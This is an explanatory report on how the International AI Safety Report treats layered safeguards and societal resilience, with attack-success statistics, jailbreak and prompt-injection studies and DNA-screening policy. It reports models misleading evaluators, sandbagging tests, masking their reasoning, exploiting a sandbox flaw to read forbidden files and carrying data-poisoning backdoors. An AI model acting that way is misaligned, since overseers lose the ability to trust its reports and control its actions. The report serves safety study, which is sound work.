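# The International AI Safety Report on defence in depth and societal resilience, 2025–2026

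## What the Report is, and how resilience became a chapter in it

The International AI Safety Report reviews the scientific literature on what advanced AI systems can do, what harm they might cause and how people can manage that harm. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform many kinds of task, like the ones behind chatbots. Governments asked for the Report, and independent researchers write it. Their chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and Turing Award winner. Since 2024 the project has produced an interim report, two full editions and two shorter Key Updates.

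Throughout, the International AI Safety Report has stated that no technical safeguard (a measure in or around an AI system that prevents harmful behaviour or traces the system's use) is reliable alone. From the start it has also described defence in depth, the use of several independent, overlapping layers of protection so that one can hold when another fails. It had no section on societal resilience until February 2026. Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand shocks and harms, keep its vital functions going through them, recover, and change so that the next one does less damage.

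### Who commissions, writes and reviews it

The project began at the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a statement from the summit's chair, records that the countries present agreed to support an "international, independent and inclusive" report on frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. As host, the UK commissioned Bengio to deliver it. The UK also provides the secretariat, through what is now its AI Security Institute, alongside staff from Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. On its page *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the UK government promised to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term home.

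On the same page, the government stated that neither industry nor governments had any influence over the content, and Bengio has written that the scientists' complete independence was a condition that mattered to him. Both assurances come from the two parties to the arrangement. Outsiders can inspect the list of names at the front of each edition and the description of the process.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe how the 2026 edition was written. A team of more than 30 people wrote the text under the chair, two lead writers (Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl) and several chapter leads. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to a panel of government nominees, to senior advisers including Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu, and to civil society and industry organisations. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft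 and OpenAI, so the companies whose safeguards the writers assessed saw the assessment before the public did. They could comment but had no vote, and the writers took up feedback "where appropriate". The number of contributors has grown from 75 for the interim report to 96 for the first full edition and more than 100 for the second.

The government nominees sit on the Expert Advisory Panel, which advises the chair and gives only technical feedback. The panel does not endorse any policy or regulatory approach. Its duties also include sharing and promoting the findings at home, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice on panel membership, last updated in July 2025. Under the principles in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) notice, the writers should acknowledge where and why experts disagree, and can record dissenting views when efforts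 at consensus fail. Sending a nominee therefore does not mean that a government endorses any finding. Thirty countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated people for the first full edition. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) count 29 countries for the second edition, all of the original 30 except the United States.

According to Bengio and colleagues, contributors to the 2026 edition disagree about how fast capabilities will improve, how severe the risks may become and how adequate current safeguards will prove. They agree that current risk management techniques are "improving but insufficient".

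No edition of the Report recommends policy. Each sets out what research has found about a measure and leaves the choice to governments. This restriction matters more for resilience than for most of the Report's subjects, because stockpiling vaccines or retraining workers takes public money and political decisions, while a developer can adopt a better content filter on its own.

### The evidence dilemma and the three kinds of risk

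Bengio and colleagues justify the Report by citing an "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain capabilities quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed, and Bengio and colleagues do not claim to know which mistake is worse. The Report aims to reduce the problem by setting out what researchers know and marking the gaps.

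The dilemma arose before the first full edition was published. Its writers stopped work on 5 December 2024. In the weeks before publication, OpenAI shared early test results for a new model, o3, and Bengio (2025) added a chair's note to *International AI Safety Report*. He wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test, one that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach, but that there was no public information yet on how the model performed in the real world.

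Developers face the same problem. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in the *International AI Safety Report*'s Second Key Update that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put extra safeguards on new models in 2025. They did so because internal testing could not rule out that the models might help someone create a biological weapon, although nobody had shown that they would.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a separate body that Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), it describes nearly the same dilemma, in which governing AI well requires scientific evidence that may become clear only after the time to act has passed. Because Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, this is not independent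 confirmation.

Since 2024 the writers have sorted risks into three categories. *Malicious use* covers people who set out to do harm with AI. *Malfunctions* are harms that nobody intends, from fabricated information up to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. *Systemic risks* come from wide deployment across society and the economy, even where each individual system works as its developer meant it to. (The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for large-scale harms from the most capable models, so the two texts do not line up on this term.) The categories have stayed put while their contents have changed a good deal:

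| Category | Sections in the January 2025 edition | Sections in the February 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals; manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Reliability; bias; loss of control | Reliability; loss of control |
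| Systemic risks | Labour markets; the global divide in AI research; market concentration and single points of failure; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour markets; human autonomy |

### From "equally important" to a section of its own

*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the interim report of May 2024, has a chapter entitled "Technical approaches to mitigate risks". The chapter excludes political, legal and social interventions but states that "these are equally important for addressing risks". It also acknowledges that nobody implements technical solutions in isolation, and that effective approaches would need technical and nontechnical safeguards to work together. Elsewhere, the report observes that experts who disagree about the large risks often do so because they have different expectations about what steps society will take to limit those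 risks and how well the steps will work. If that is right, a review that excludes society's response omits part of what the experts disagree about.

The interim report already included defence in depth. It called layering several measures "a practical strategy" because no existing method could give even a partial guarantee of safety. It illustrated the idea with the Swiss cheese model from safety engineering, in which every slice has holes but a stack of slices lets less through. The layers it described were close to the AI system and included filters on inputs and outputs, a human who can override a decision, and interfaces that limit what a system can touch.

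The full edition of January 2025 widened the scope slightly. Its chapter is called "Technical approaches to risk management", and the table of contents lists no section on resilience, though it lists one on "societal challenges", which concerns obstacles to managing risk. Section 3.1, an overview of risk management, explains defence in depth with the example of infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing each fail some of the time but together cut infections substantially. For general-purpose AI, it says, the layers will include controls on "the broader ecosystem" as well as on the model. Its examples are controls on training data, such as certain DNA sequences, and on the equipment and reagents that an attacker would need. Restrictions on who can buy a reagent are not part of any AI system, and the 2026 edition would class such measures as resilience.

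In Section 3.1, the writers also warn that methods like defence in depth are unlikely to be enough on their own, because they are designed to prevent accidents, malfunctions and malicious use and are not generally sufficient for "more complex systemic risks". For example, a filter can stop a dangerous request, but there is no request to stop when a million firms each make a lawful, sensible decision to hire fewer junior staff.

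In March 2025, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticised the January edition for concentrating on technical mitigation. The response comes from system safety, a branch of engineering that looks for the causes of accidents in the interactions between the parts of a larger system, including people and institutions. It credits the writers with discussing competitive pressure on developers and the gap between what companies and governments know, but it argues that reliability and safety are different, though related. The criticism is fair as a description of the chapter's title and table of contents. It is less fair to section 3.1, where the writers described system safety engineering and its central lesson, that accidents can have more complex causes than the failure of a component, though they had not yet organised a chapter around it.

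Two Key Updates followed in the autumn. The *International AI Safety Report*'s First Key Update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), published in October, explained that the new format was introduced because AI moves too quickly for one yearly publication to keep pace. It dealt with capabilities and their implications for risk, including gold-medal results on International Mathematical Olympiad problems and laboratory studies in which some models recognised that they were being evaluated and misled the evaluators.

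The Second Key Update, published in November 2025, covered safeguards and included resilience in its defence-in-depth scheme. A Swiss cheese diagram shows four layers: measures developers apply while training a model, measures they apply when building it into a product, monitoring after release, and societal resilience. The update includes the last layer "for comprehensiveness" and leaves discussion of it to the next full edition.

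That edition came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before the AI Impact Summit in India, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The third chapter, whose title no longer includes the word "technical", is now called "Risk management" and ends with section 3.5, "Building societal resilience", which is about eight pages long. The executive summary explains that because risk management measures have limitations, they will probably fail to prevent some incidents, and society needs ways to absorb those and recover. The Report includes resilience as another layer of defence in depth, at the level of society.

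The 2026 edition widened the range of responses but narrowed the range of risks. After what Bengio calls extensive consultation, it covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and no longer covers bias, privacy, copyright or environmental impact. Bengio and his colleagues argue that the evidence dilemma is most severe where scientific understanding is weakest, and that others, including the UN panel, can cover the broader effects of AI.

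The section on market concentration and single points of failure also disappeared, in the same edition that gave resilience its own section. For the resilience theme this is the strangest loss, because few risks call more plainly for resilience. The interim report described the concern that sectors such as finance and healthcare might come to rely on the same few AI systems, so that one bug or vulnerability could disrupt all of them at once.

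The 2026 edition draws on evidence published before December 2025. No further Key Update or full edition appears to have come out between February and early December 2026, so the Report's most recent evidence is a year old. Bengio wrote in the First Key Update that significant changes in the field can happen within months, and sometimes weeks.

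## Why the Report holds that no single technical safeguard is enough

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues list 17 kinds of technical safeguard and give a use and a limit for each. Some apply while a developer trains the model, some while a company runs it in a product, and others only once the model and its outputs are in circulation.

### Safeguards in training

The earliest safeguard is data filtering, in which developers remove dangerous material from a model's training data so that the model never acquires a harmful ability. Filtering works better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. It is hard to do thoroughly because the datasets are enormous, the filters make mistakes, and whether a document is harmful often depends on context. Developers also have commercial reasons to leave in some abilities that can be misused, such as strong coding skills, which are valuable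 to honest customers but also useful in a cyberattack.

Large training datasets also make sabotage easier. The Second Key Update describes research in which as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data made a model produce unwanted outputs whenever it received a particular prompt. This held regardless of the model's size, so a filter that misses a few hundred malicious documents may not prevent the attack.

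Developers then shape the model's behaviour, mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. This teaches models much helpful and harmless behaviour, but raters reward what they like and what they can check. Models trained this way sometimes flatter the user, and a rater without medical training may miss an error in a confident answer about blood thinners.

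In adversarial training, developers counter deliberate misuse by attacking their own model and training it to refuse. Nearly all developers do this with their leading models, but they need an example of a failure before they can train against it. Attackers who find a new failure can therefore exploit it until the next update.

### Safeguards in use and afterwards

Once a model is running, its operator can screen what goes in and what comes out. Bengio and colleagues rate such content filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though they use extra computing power and some attacks still get past them. Operators can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before they answer. But if developers use that reasoning as a training signal, the model can learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while still behaving badly. Anthropic's *System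 Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, reported that few models the company had tested were better at controlling the contents of their own reasoning. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

Human oversight is essential in some settings, such as medicine, but no person can approve every reply in a chat service with millions of users. People also tend to trust an AI system more than it deserves, which is called automation bias. Sandboxing confines an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, to an environment where it can do little damage, but where it also cannot send an email its user wants sent. Sandboxes also have flaws, and an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 use one such flaw to read files it should not have reached. Anthropic rated that incident as low in severity, and there were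 more serious ones that year.

Watermarks are faint patterns in AI-generated text, images or sound that let a detector identify the material's source. People can remove or forge them, and companies apply them inconsistently. Even a perfect watermark would help only after a fake image exists, when an investigator is trying to trace it.

### The evaluation gap

These limits would matter less if developers could measure them precisely before release. Engineers in mature safety-critical industries often have to show that a system meets a numerical reliability threshold. According to Bengio and colleagues, nobody can yet do this for general-purpose AI. They describe an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a model behaves in real use.

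One problem is that many benchmarks do not measure what they are meant to. A model can often use a shortcut to answer a multiple-choice question correctly. In one study that the Report describes, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Another study examined more than 300,000 real medical interactions with models that had strong benchmark results, and still found unsafe or ambiguous answers. Models have also become better at recognising when they are being tested, and in experiments some have deliberately underperformed on tests.

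A developer testing a safeguard such as a filter therefore mostly learns how it handles the attacks the testers thought of. The published success rates below have the same weakness.

### How often attacks succeed

The Report's main figures concern prompt injection, an input designed to make an AI system disregard its safeguards or instructions. Attackers often place it in an email or web page that an agent will read while working for someone else. A 2025 study by Zou and colleagues, cited in the Report, crowd-sourced more than 60,000 successful attacks against leading models, but that count does not measure how often attacks succeed. The Report also gives a success rate, which was about half for sophisticated attackers who had ten tries. Developers measured the rates behind this figure shortly after releasing models between spring 2024 and summer 2025, and the rates fell over that period.

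*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports on a newer public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 indirect prompt injection attempts on 13 models. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and also hid it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts, and they succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

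The competition's organiser, Gray Swan, also turned attacks from such contests into a fixed benchmark. On a 2026 version with 1,804 attacks, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.7% of cases within ten attempts and 1.0% within fifteen. The best result among other developers' models was 9.2% within fifteen attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic published the comparison, in which its own model, Fable 5.1, did best. The benchmark also favours new models, because the attacks predate their release. Anthropic left out models that took part in the competitions, acknowledging that they usually do worse because people tailored attacks to them.

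*INFUSE* (2026), an October benchmark that includes some older and smaller models, found that an average of 19.6% of attacks succeeded when the models had no added defences. So "half the time in ten tries" is out of date for the best-defended models, at least against known attacks, but still roughly right for many others.

Expert attackers do better than any fixed list of attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for universal jailbreaks, techniques that override a model's refusals across many kinds of harmful request. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI found one in every system it tested. But for biological misuse, the expert time needed rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Davies (2025), an AISI researcher, put the increase at roughly ten minutes to seven hours in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. Davies also found that a model's general capability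 explained only about a tenth of the variation in its resistance, and concluded that the gains come from engineering effort. This suggests that safeguards currently make misuse slower and harder, to a degree that depends on the developer's effort.

### Open-weight models lose most of the layers

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. Researchers and small companies benefit a good deal because they can study and adapt models they could never afford to train. But anyone who downloads a model can run it without the developer's filters, and the developer can't monitor how it is used or take it back. The only safeguards that remain are those built in during training, and further training can undo many of them. Davies estimated that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Modified open-weight image generators have already become the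 most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, as Bengio noted in the Second Key Update.

Data filtering matters most here, because it is difficult to restore knowledge that a model never had. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering can be ten times more effective at preventing harmful retraining than defences that developers add after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities. The comparison rests on a single study, *Deep Ignorance* by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, and Stephen Casper is also in the Report's writing group. The result is promising, but other researchers need to replicate it.

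The 2026 edition put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. Recent estimates put the gap at about three to seven months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average of about four months from the research group Epoch AI. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, at six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

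The lag between closed and open-weight models is roughly how long a capability is available only with the full set of safeguards. Anthropic judged that the model under Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, so it released Fable with extra safeguards. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1's general score when its weights were released 64 days later. A general score does not measure knowledge of weapons, so the match does not show that Kimi offers the same help. But it suggests that safeguards on closed models delay unrestricted access to a capability by months, and probably not years.

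### What a second layer is worth

Because every safeguard has holes, the Report recommends layering them. In its Swiss cheese diagram, harm gets through only where the holes in all the slices line up. The 2026 edition defines the layers broadly, as technical, organisational and societal measures, with societal resilience as the outermost. It keeps the comparison with infection control, which is apt because vaccines, masks and hand-washing work at different points and tend to fail for different reasons. But the comparison understates the risk because, unlike a virus, a person attacking an AI system can deliberately look for a way through every layer.

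*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". If layers fail independently, an attack's chance of beating all of them is the product of its chances of beating each one.

The Report's ten-try figure can illustrate this, though the other assumptions here are invented. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A 50% chance in ten tries then means that *p* is about 6.7%. With a second layer that is equally strong and fully independent, a single try succeeds 0.45% of the time, and the chance of success in ten tries drops from 50% to about 4.4%. An attacker who makes 100 tries still has about a 36% chance of succeeding at least once.

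If the two layers share a weakness, so that a fifth of the attempts that beat the first automatically beat the second as well, the ten-try figure rises to about 16%, and the defender loses a large part of the benefit to a modest overlap.

Real attempts are not independent either, which helps the defender. VentureBeat reported results from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface. Without added safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. At that rate, at least one of 200 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed, but the actual figure was 78.6%, presumably because attacks on some tasks fail however often they are repeated. With the added safeguards, the figure after 200 attempts fell to 57.1%. The extra layer helped, but much less than multiplying the failure rates of separate layers might suggest.

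### Whether the layers are independent

The Report's definition of defence in depth requires "independent" layers. In section 3.1 of the same edition, Bengio and colleagues write that even models that look independent may share vulnerabilities, because separately developed systems seem to process information in similar ways. This is a reason to doubt that AI-based layers meet the requirement. The section also retains the concern about single points of failure, which no longer had its own section in 2026.

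Evidence from the competition supports this. Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had worked on the most robust models and tried them on others, where 44% to 81% succeeded. Attacks on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. An attacker who has beaten the most robust model therefore has a good chance of also beating a second model that checks the first one's work.

Developers still sometimes assume that their safeguards are independent. Anthropic's coding agent has one layer that inspects incoming data for injected instructions and another that blocks dangerous actions. According to the system card, an attack "would have to defeat both independently to succeed". The layers act at different points, which is a good reason to expect some independence. But only measurement can show how much, and until recently hardly anyone had measured it.

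Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested whether safeguards fail independently, using 1,119 labelled actions that an AI agent might propose, 560 of which should be blocked. Yang checked the actions with a set of fixed rules, which match patterns in the text, and with four language models acting as judges. Two judges that each missed 10.5% of the bad actions would together have missed 1.1% if their errors were independent, but they missed 5.2%. The rules and one judge together missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. By Yang's measure, two AI judges are equivalent to about 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers when a referral to a human counts as a miss, and the rules plus a judge are equivalent to about two.

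Yang's correlations show what this would do to the illustration above. (A correlation of 0 means independence and 1 means that the layers always fail together. The "one fifth" overlap is a correlation of 0.2.)

| Arrangement, with each layer letting through 6.7% of tries | Success in 10 tries | Success in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 50% | 99.9% |
| Two layers, independent | 4.4% | 36% |
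| Two layers, correlation 0.014 (Yang's median for rules plus a judge) | 5.2% | 42% |
| Two layers, correlation 0.2 | 16% | 82% |
| Two layers, correlation 0.43 (Yang's median for two judges) | 27% | 96% |

The setup in the last row is still much better than one layer, at least over ten tries. But a company that stacks two similar AI filters and multiplies their error rates will think it is about six times safer than it really is.

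Yang also found that a layer's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to what it adds. An extra pack of rules cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth but caught nothing that the judges had let through. However, nobody in the study was trying to beat the system, which is an important gap. A determined attacker could write actions that no rule matches. Even without an attacker, the rule layer missed more than half on the one set of actions from outside the area its rules were written for.

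In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) included attackers who knew the defences. They put seven safeguards around two small open-weight models from 2023 and tried to obtain 100 kinds of harmful output. On the main test model, nearly all the protection came from a separate classifier, which cut the attackers' success rate from 74% to 3%. Another safeguard cut it only to 65%, and the other five made no measurable difference. When they switched to another style of attack with a thirtieth of the computing budget, the attackers succeeded against the classifier 19% of the time. Seven safeguards can therefore give little more protection than one, and that one may be strong only against the attack its designers had in mind.

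They also examined why safeguards fail together, and found that much of the overlap arose because some harmful outputs are easier to extract than others, whatever the defence. Within the precision of the experiment, the failures of any two safeguards overlapped no more than the results of two separate runs of the same attack on a model with no safeguards. Yang could not separate the effect of similar design from that of the requests either. The evidence therefore establishes that layers of this sort do not fail independently, but not that similar design is the reason. A different kind of filter will help as a second layer if similar design is at fault, but it may not help much if some requests are hard to stop.

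Layered safeguards also accumulate false alarms. The full stack refused 83% of a set of harmless test prompts, a rate few companies would accept in a product. Alotaibi and Ahmed had predicted 60% from testing each safeguard separately.

These findings weaken the diagram's claim of "much stronger protection" where the slices are all AI filters around one model, but they don't refute defence in depth. Bengio had already warned in the Second Key Update that attackers can design attacks to break each of several layers. The Report's broader notion of layers holds up fairly well. A supplier's check on who is buying a dangerous reagent works very differently from a language model's content filter, so it seems unlikely that the same trick would defeat both. This is an inference from how the two work, since neither study tested anything outside the AI system.

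Bengio and colleagues also keep the January 2025 edition's reservation about systemic risks, writing that defence in depth "may play less of a role" there. For these risks, the 2026 edition refers readers to its section on societal resilience, but it also calls societal resilience a layer of defence in depth. These descriptions are consistent only if this outermost layer, unlike the others, helps people cope with harms that nothing blocked.

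## What the Report means by societal resilience, and how strong its evidence is

In Section 3.5 of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe a resilient society as one that can resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to the harms that general-purpose AI may bring. They argue for building resilience because technical safeguards will sometimes fail, and because no single developer could prevent the harms that arise from the way AI systems interact with institutions, infrastructure and one another.

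The second reason would hold even if every safeguard were perfect. Suppose a dozen banks each use a sound AI system to manage risk, and all twelve respond to the same bad news by selling. The market falls further than any of them expected, although nothing malfunctioned. A rule that halts trading might help, but a better content filter would not. Bengio and colleagues have the least evidence here, and they write that it is particularly sparse on how AI interacts with financial, educational and healthcare systems.

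The example given of knock-on effects does not involve AI. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights still ran late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work.

### One attack, four functions

Bengio and colleagues sort resilience measures by what they do before, during and after a shock. A biological attack planned with help from AI shows how the four functions work together.

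*Resist* measures make the attack less likely or less severe. For example, laboratories buy custom DNA online, and suppliers can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. These checks work the same way whether the customer learned from a chatbot or a textbook. *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, a strategy from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, calls synthetic DNA the most promising point to intervene, because an order reveals who the customer is and what they want.

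If the attack goes ahead, *absorb* measures keep society working through it. Detection networks spot the outbreak early, and contact tracing and quarantine slow its spread. *Recover* measures restore normal life, mainly with stockpiled vaccines, antibiotics and medical equipment. Nobody knows in advance which pathogen an attacker will choose, so a stockpile may lack the right vaccines or drugs. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba therefore gives priority to defences that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment and indoor air cleaning. (Zaremba co-founded OpenAI and runs the resilience programme of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.) *Adapt* measures make society less vulnerable to the next attack. The Report's example is stronger international governance of biosecurity.

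A single organisation can do much more by itself against cyberattacks than against a disease outbreak, since no company can run a quarantine. It can require a second proof of identity at login, isolate infected machines and restore its data from offline copies without paying a ransom. Organisations also have long practice in responding to cyber incidents. Bengio and colleagues rate those procedures as relatively mature, while they call the detection of AI-generated content nascent.

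The table condenses the Report's examples.

| Risk | Resist | Absorb | Recover | Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical attacks | Screening of DNA orders and customers | Early detection, contact tracing, quarantine | Stockpiles of vaccines, antibiotics and equipment | Stronger international governance |
| Cyberattacks | Multi-factor authentication; regular checks for weaknesses | Isolation of infected systems while backups run vital services | Restoration from offline copies | Incentives for better security; incident reporting |
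| Fake content, crime and manipulation | Media literacy; disclosure of AI-generated content | Real-time detection and labelling | Corrections and notices to the public | Legal liability for undisclosed fakes |
| Labour markets | Early warning for occupations at risk; wider digital access | Training partnerships; unemployment insurance | Reskilling and redevelopment programmes | Lifelong learning |
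| Any risk | Public education; outside audits; simulations | Human oversight that keeps services going when AI fails | Incident response protocols | Insurance; new standards |

The labour row fits the scheme least well. A slow decline in junior hiring has no clear moment of impact, so it is hard to say when resisting ends and absorbing begins.

### Where the framework comes from

The four verbs are common in disaster planning. *Resilience*, a glossary entry from the UN's disaster-risk office (UNDRR), contains all four, along with "accommodate" and "transform".

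*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already set out a similar approach for AI. It describes harm as a chain in which someone develops a capability, the capability spreads to users, one of them uses it dangerously, and this causes an initial harm and then wider effects. Technical safeguards and limits on access act on the first two links. "Adaptation" acts on the rest, by avoiding the dangerous use, defending against the initial harm and remedying the wider effects. For example, a company targeted by a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive emails can make its staff's contact details harder to find (avoid), train staff to spot the emails (defend) and keep false documents on its servers so that a thief cannot trust what he steals (remedy).

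Bernardi and colleagues argue that the first two links become harder to control as AI gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. If governments regulated every system above a fixed level of capability, they would eventually have to supervise individual citizens, which Bernardi and colleagues consider impractical and undesirable. They compare the choice to climate policy, where countries cut emissions but also adapt to the warming that happens anyway. They cite an OECD estimate that adaptation receives 27% of climate finance.

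They also argue that adaptation preserves benefits that safeguards remove. Removing virology from a model's knowledge may hinder a terrorist, but it also hinders students and people working on cures. A society with good DNA screening and plenty of vaccine capacity can leave more of that knowledge in the model at acceptable risk.

Bernardi and colleagues' definition has a clearer boundary than the Report's. It holds fixed which AI capabilities exist and who has them, so a change to the AI system never counts as adaptation. The Report's list of resilience measures includes audits before a system's release and human oversight of its operation, which also appear in the same chapter as ways to manage the AI itself. A reader who counts layers could easily count these twice. The loose boundary also makes spending hard to add up. The idea has spread anyway, and Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus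 2026* (2026), a research agenda, has a chapter on it.

### How much of this has anyone tested?

Bengio and colleagues describe current efforts as "uneven and largely untested". They acknowledge that the examples in their table come from risks that did not involve AI, and that there is little concrete evidence of how well the measures work against harms that involve AI.

This matters more for some measures than for others. Quarantine should slow a contagious disease whether or not AI helped someone create it, so a century of public health experience is still useful. But media literacy lessons that teach people to spot clumsy fakes become less useful as the fakes improve. Bengio and colleagues add that results from one language, region or income group may not apply to another.

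Measuring a country's resilience is hard even without a crisis. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025), which the Report cites, proposes indicators for a society's vulnerability, its ability to cope immediately after a shock and its ability to adapt over years. For cyber risks, these might include reliance on digital services, the number of security professionals and how quickly people install software updates.

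They tried the framework on Australia using public data. They identified some likely gaps, including medical stockpiles and the screening of biological and chemical purchases, but could not tell whether the country was resilient enough. No one has defined how much resilience is enough, and many of their sources only ranked countries against one another. They also found no cybersecurity index with data detailed enough to be useful. Australia is rich and has good statistics, so the answer will be less clear for almost every other country.

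The Report also reproduces a World Economic Forum survey in which 409 people from 57 countries rated preparedness for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The survey measures confidence, and respondents may be confident because their country has not yet faced such an attack.

### DNA screening in practice

The clearest evidence from 2026 concerns DNA screening, where the software looks better than its use.

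AI design tools can rewrite a dangerous protein so that its sequence no longer closely resembles the original, which could let an order evade screening software that relies on resemblance. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) reports a test of four screening tools on small pieces of rewritten proteins. The tools' makers had recently patched them against this problem. Two tools reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA), exceeding the standard in the US screening framework, and the other two improved after upgrades. Even so, Horvitz argues that the field urgently needs other methods because design tools keep advancing.

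These results apply only where a supplier uses the software. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. Actual coverage may be higher, since some suppliers may screen without saying so publicly and large suppliers fill more orders. But the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) found that practices differ substantially among suppliers that screen.

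Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a funder in the field. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want enough secrecy that an attacker can't tell which suppliers are lax. This secrecy is sensible, but it makes the first two targets harder for outsiders to check. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a plan to address this problem by sending test orders to suppliers through their normal channels and publishing anonymous results. No results appear to have come out yet.

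By IFP's count, fewer than 50 people in the world work full-time on the security of DNA synthesis.

Government policy has been slow and unsteady. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the US government revised its voluntary guidance in 2023 and then made screening a condition of federal funding by executive order, but another order reversed this in mid-2025. A new policy followed on 5 November 2026. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a summary of reporting by *Science*, federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers that check customers and screen orders. The government is phasing in the rules over 340 days, so they will take full effect in October 2027, about four years after the revised guidance.

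Biosecurity specialists welcomed the policy but pointed to gaps in it. Kevin Esvelt of MIT noted that it covers only federally funded researchers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* makes the same objection and looks to Congress to close the gap. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worried that the policy does not cover DNA-making machines already in laboratories and applies only in the United States. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful about the policy's effect abroad, since foreign suppliers that want American customers may adopt the American rules.

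Gronvall also said screening was only one of many tools and wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. In the Report's terms, she wanted society to be better able to absorb harm and recover from it, because resistance will sometimes fail.

### When a defence also helps the attacker

AI can strengthen many of these measures, but the same abilities may also help attackers. Bengio and colleagues discuss this as the offence–defence balance, the relative advantage of attackers and defenders. When the balance shifts towards attackers, harms become more likely or more damaging.

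An AI agent that finds an unknown software flaw can help the owner repair it or a criminal exploit it. The Report's best example of defensive use is Google's Big Sleep agent, which reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit a vulnerability in 2025. This is a single incident reported by Google itself, and the Report gives no estimate of how many attacks such tools have prevented overall.

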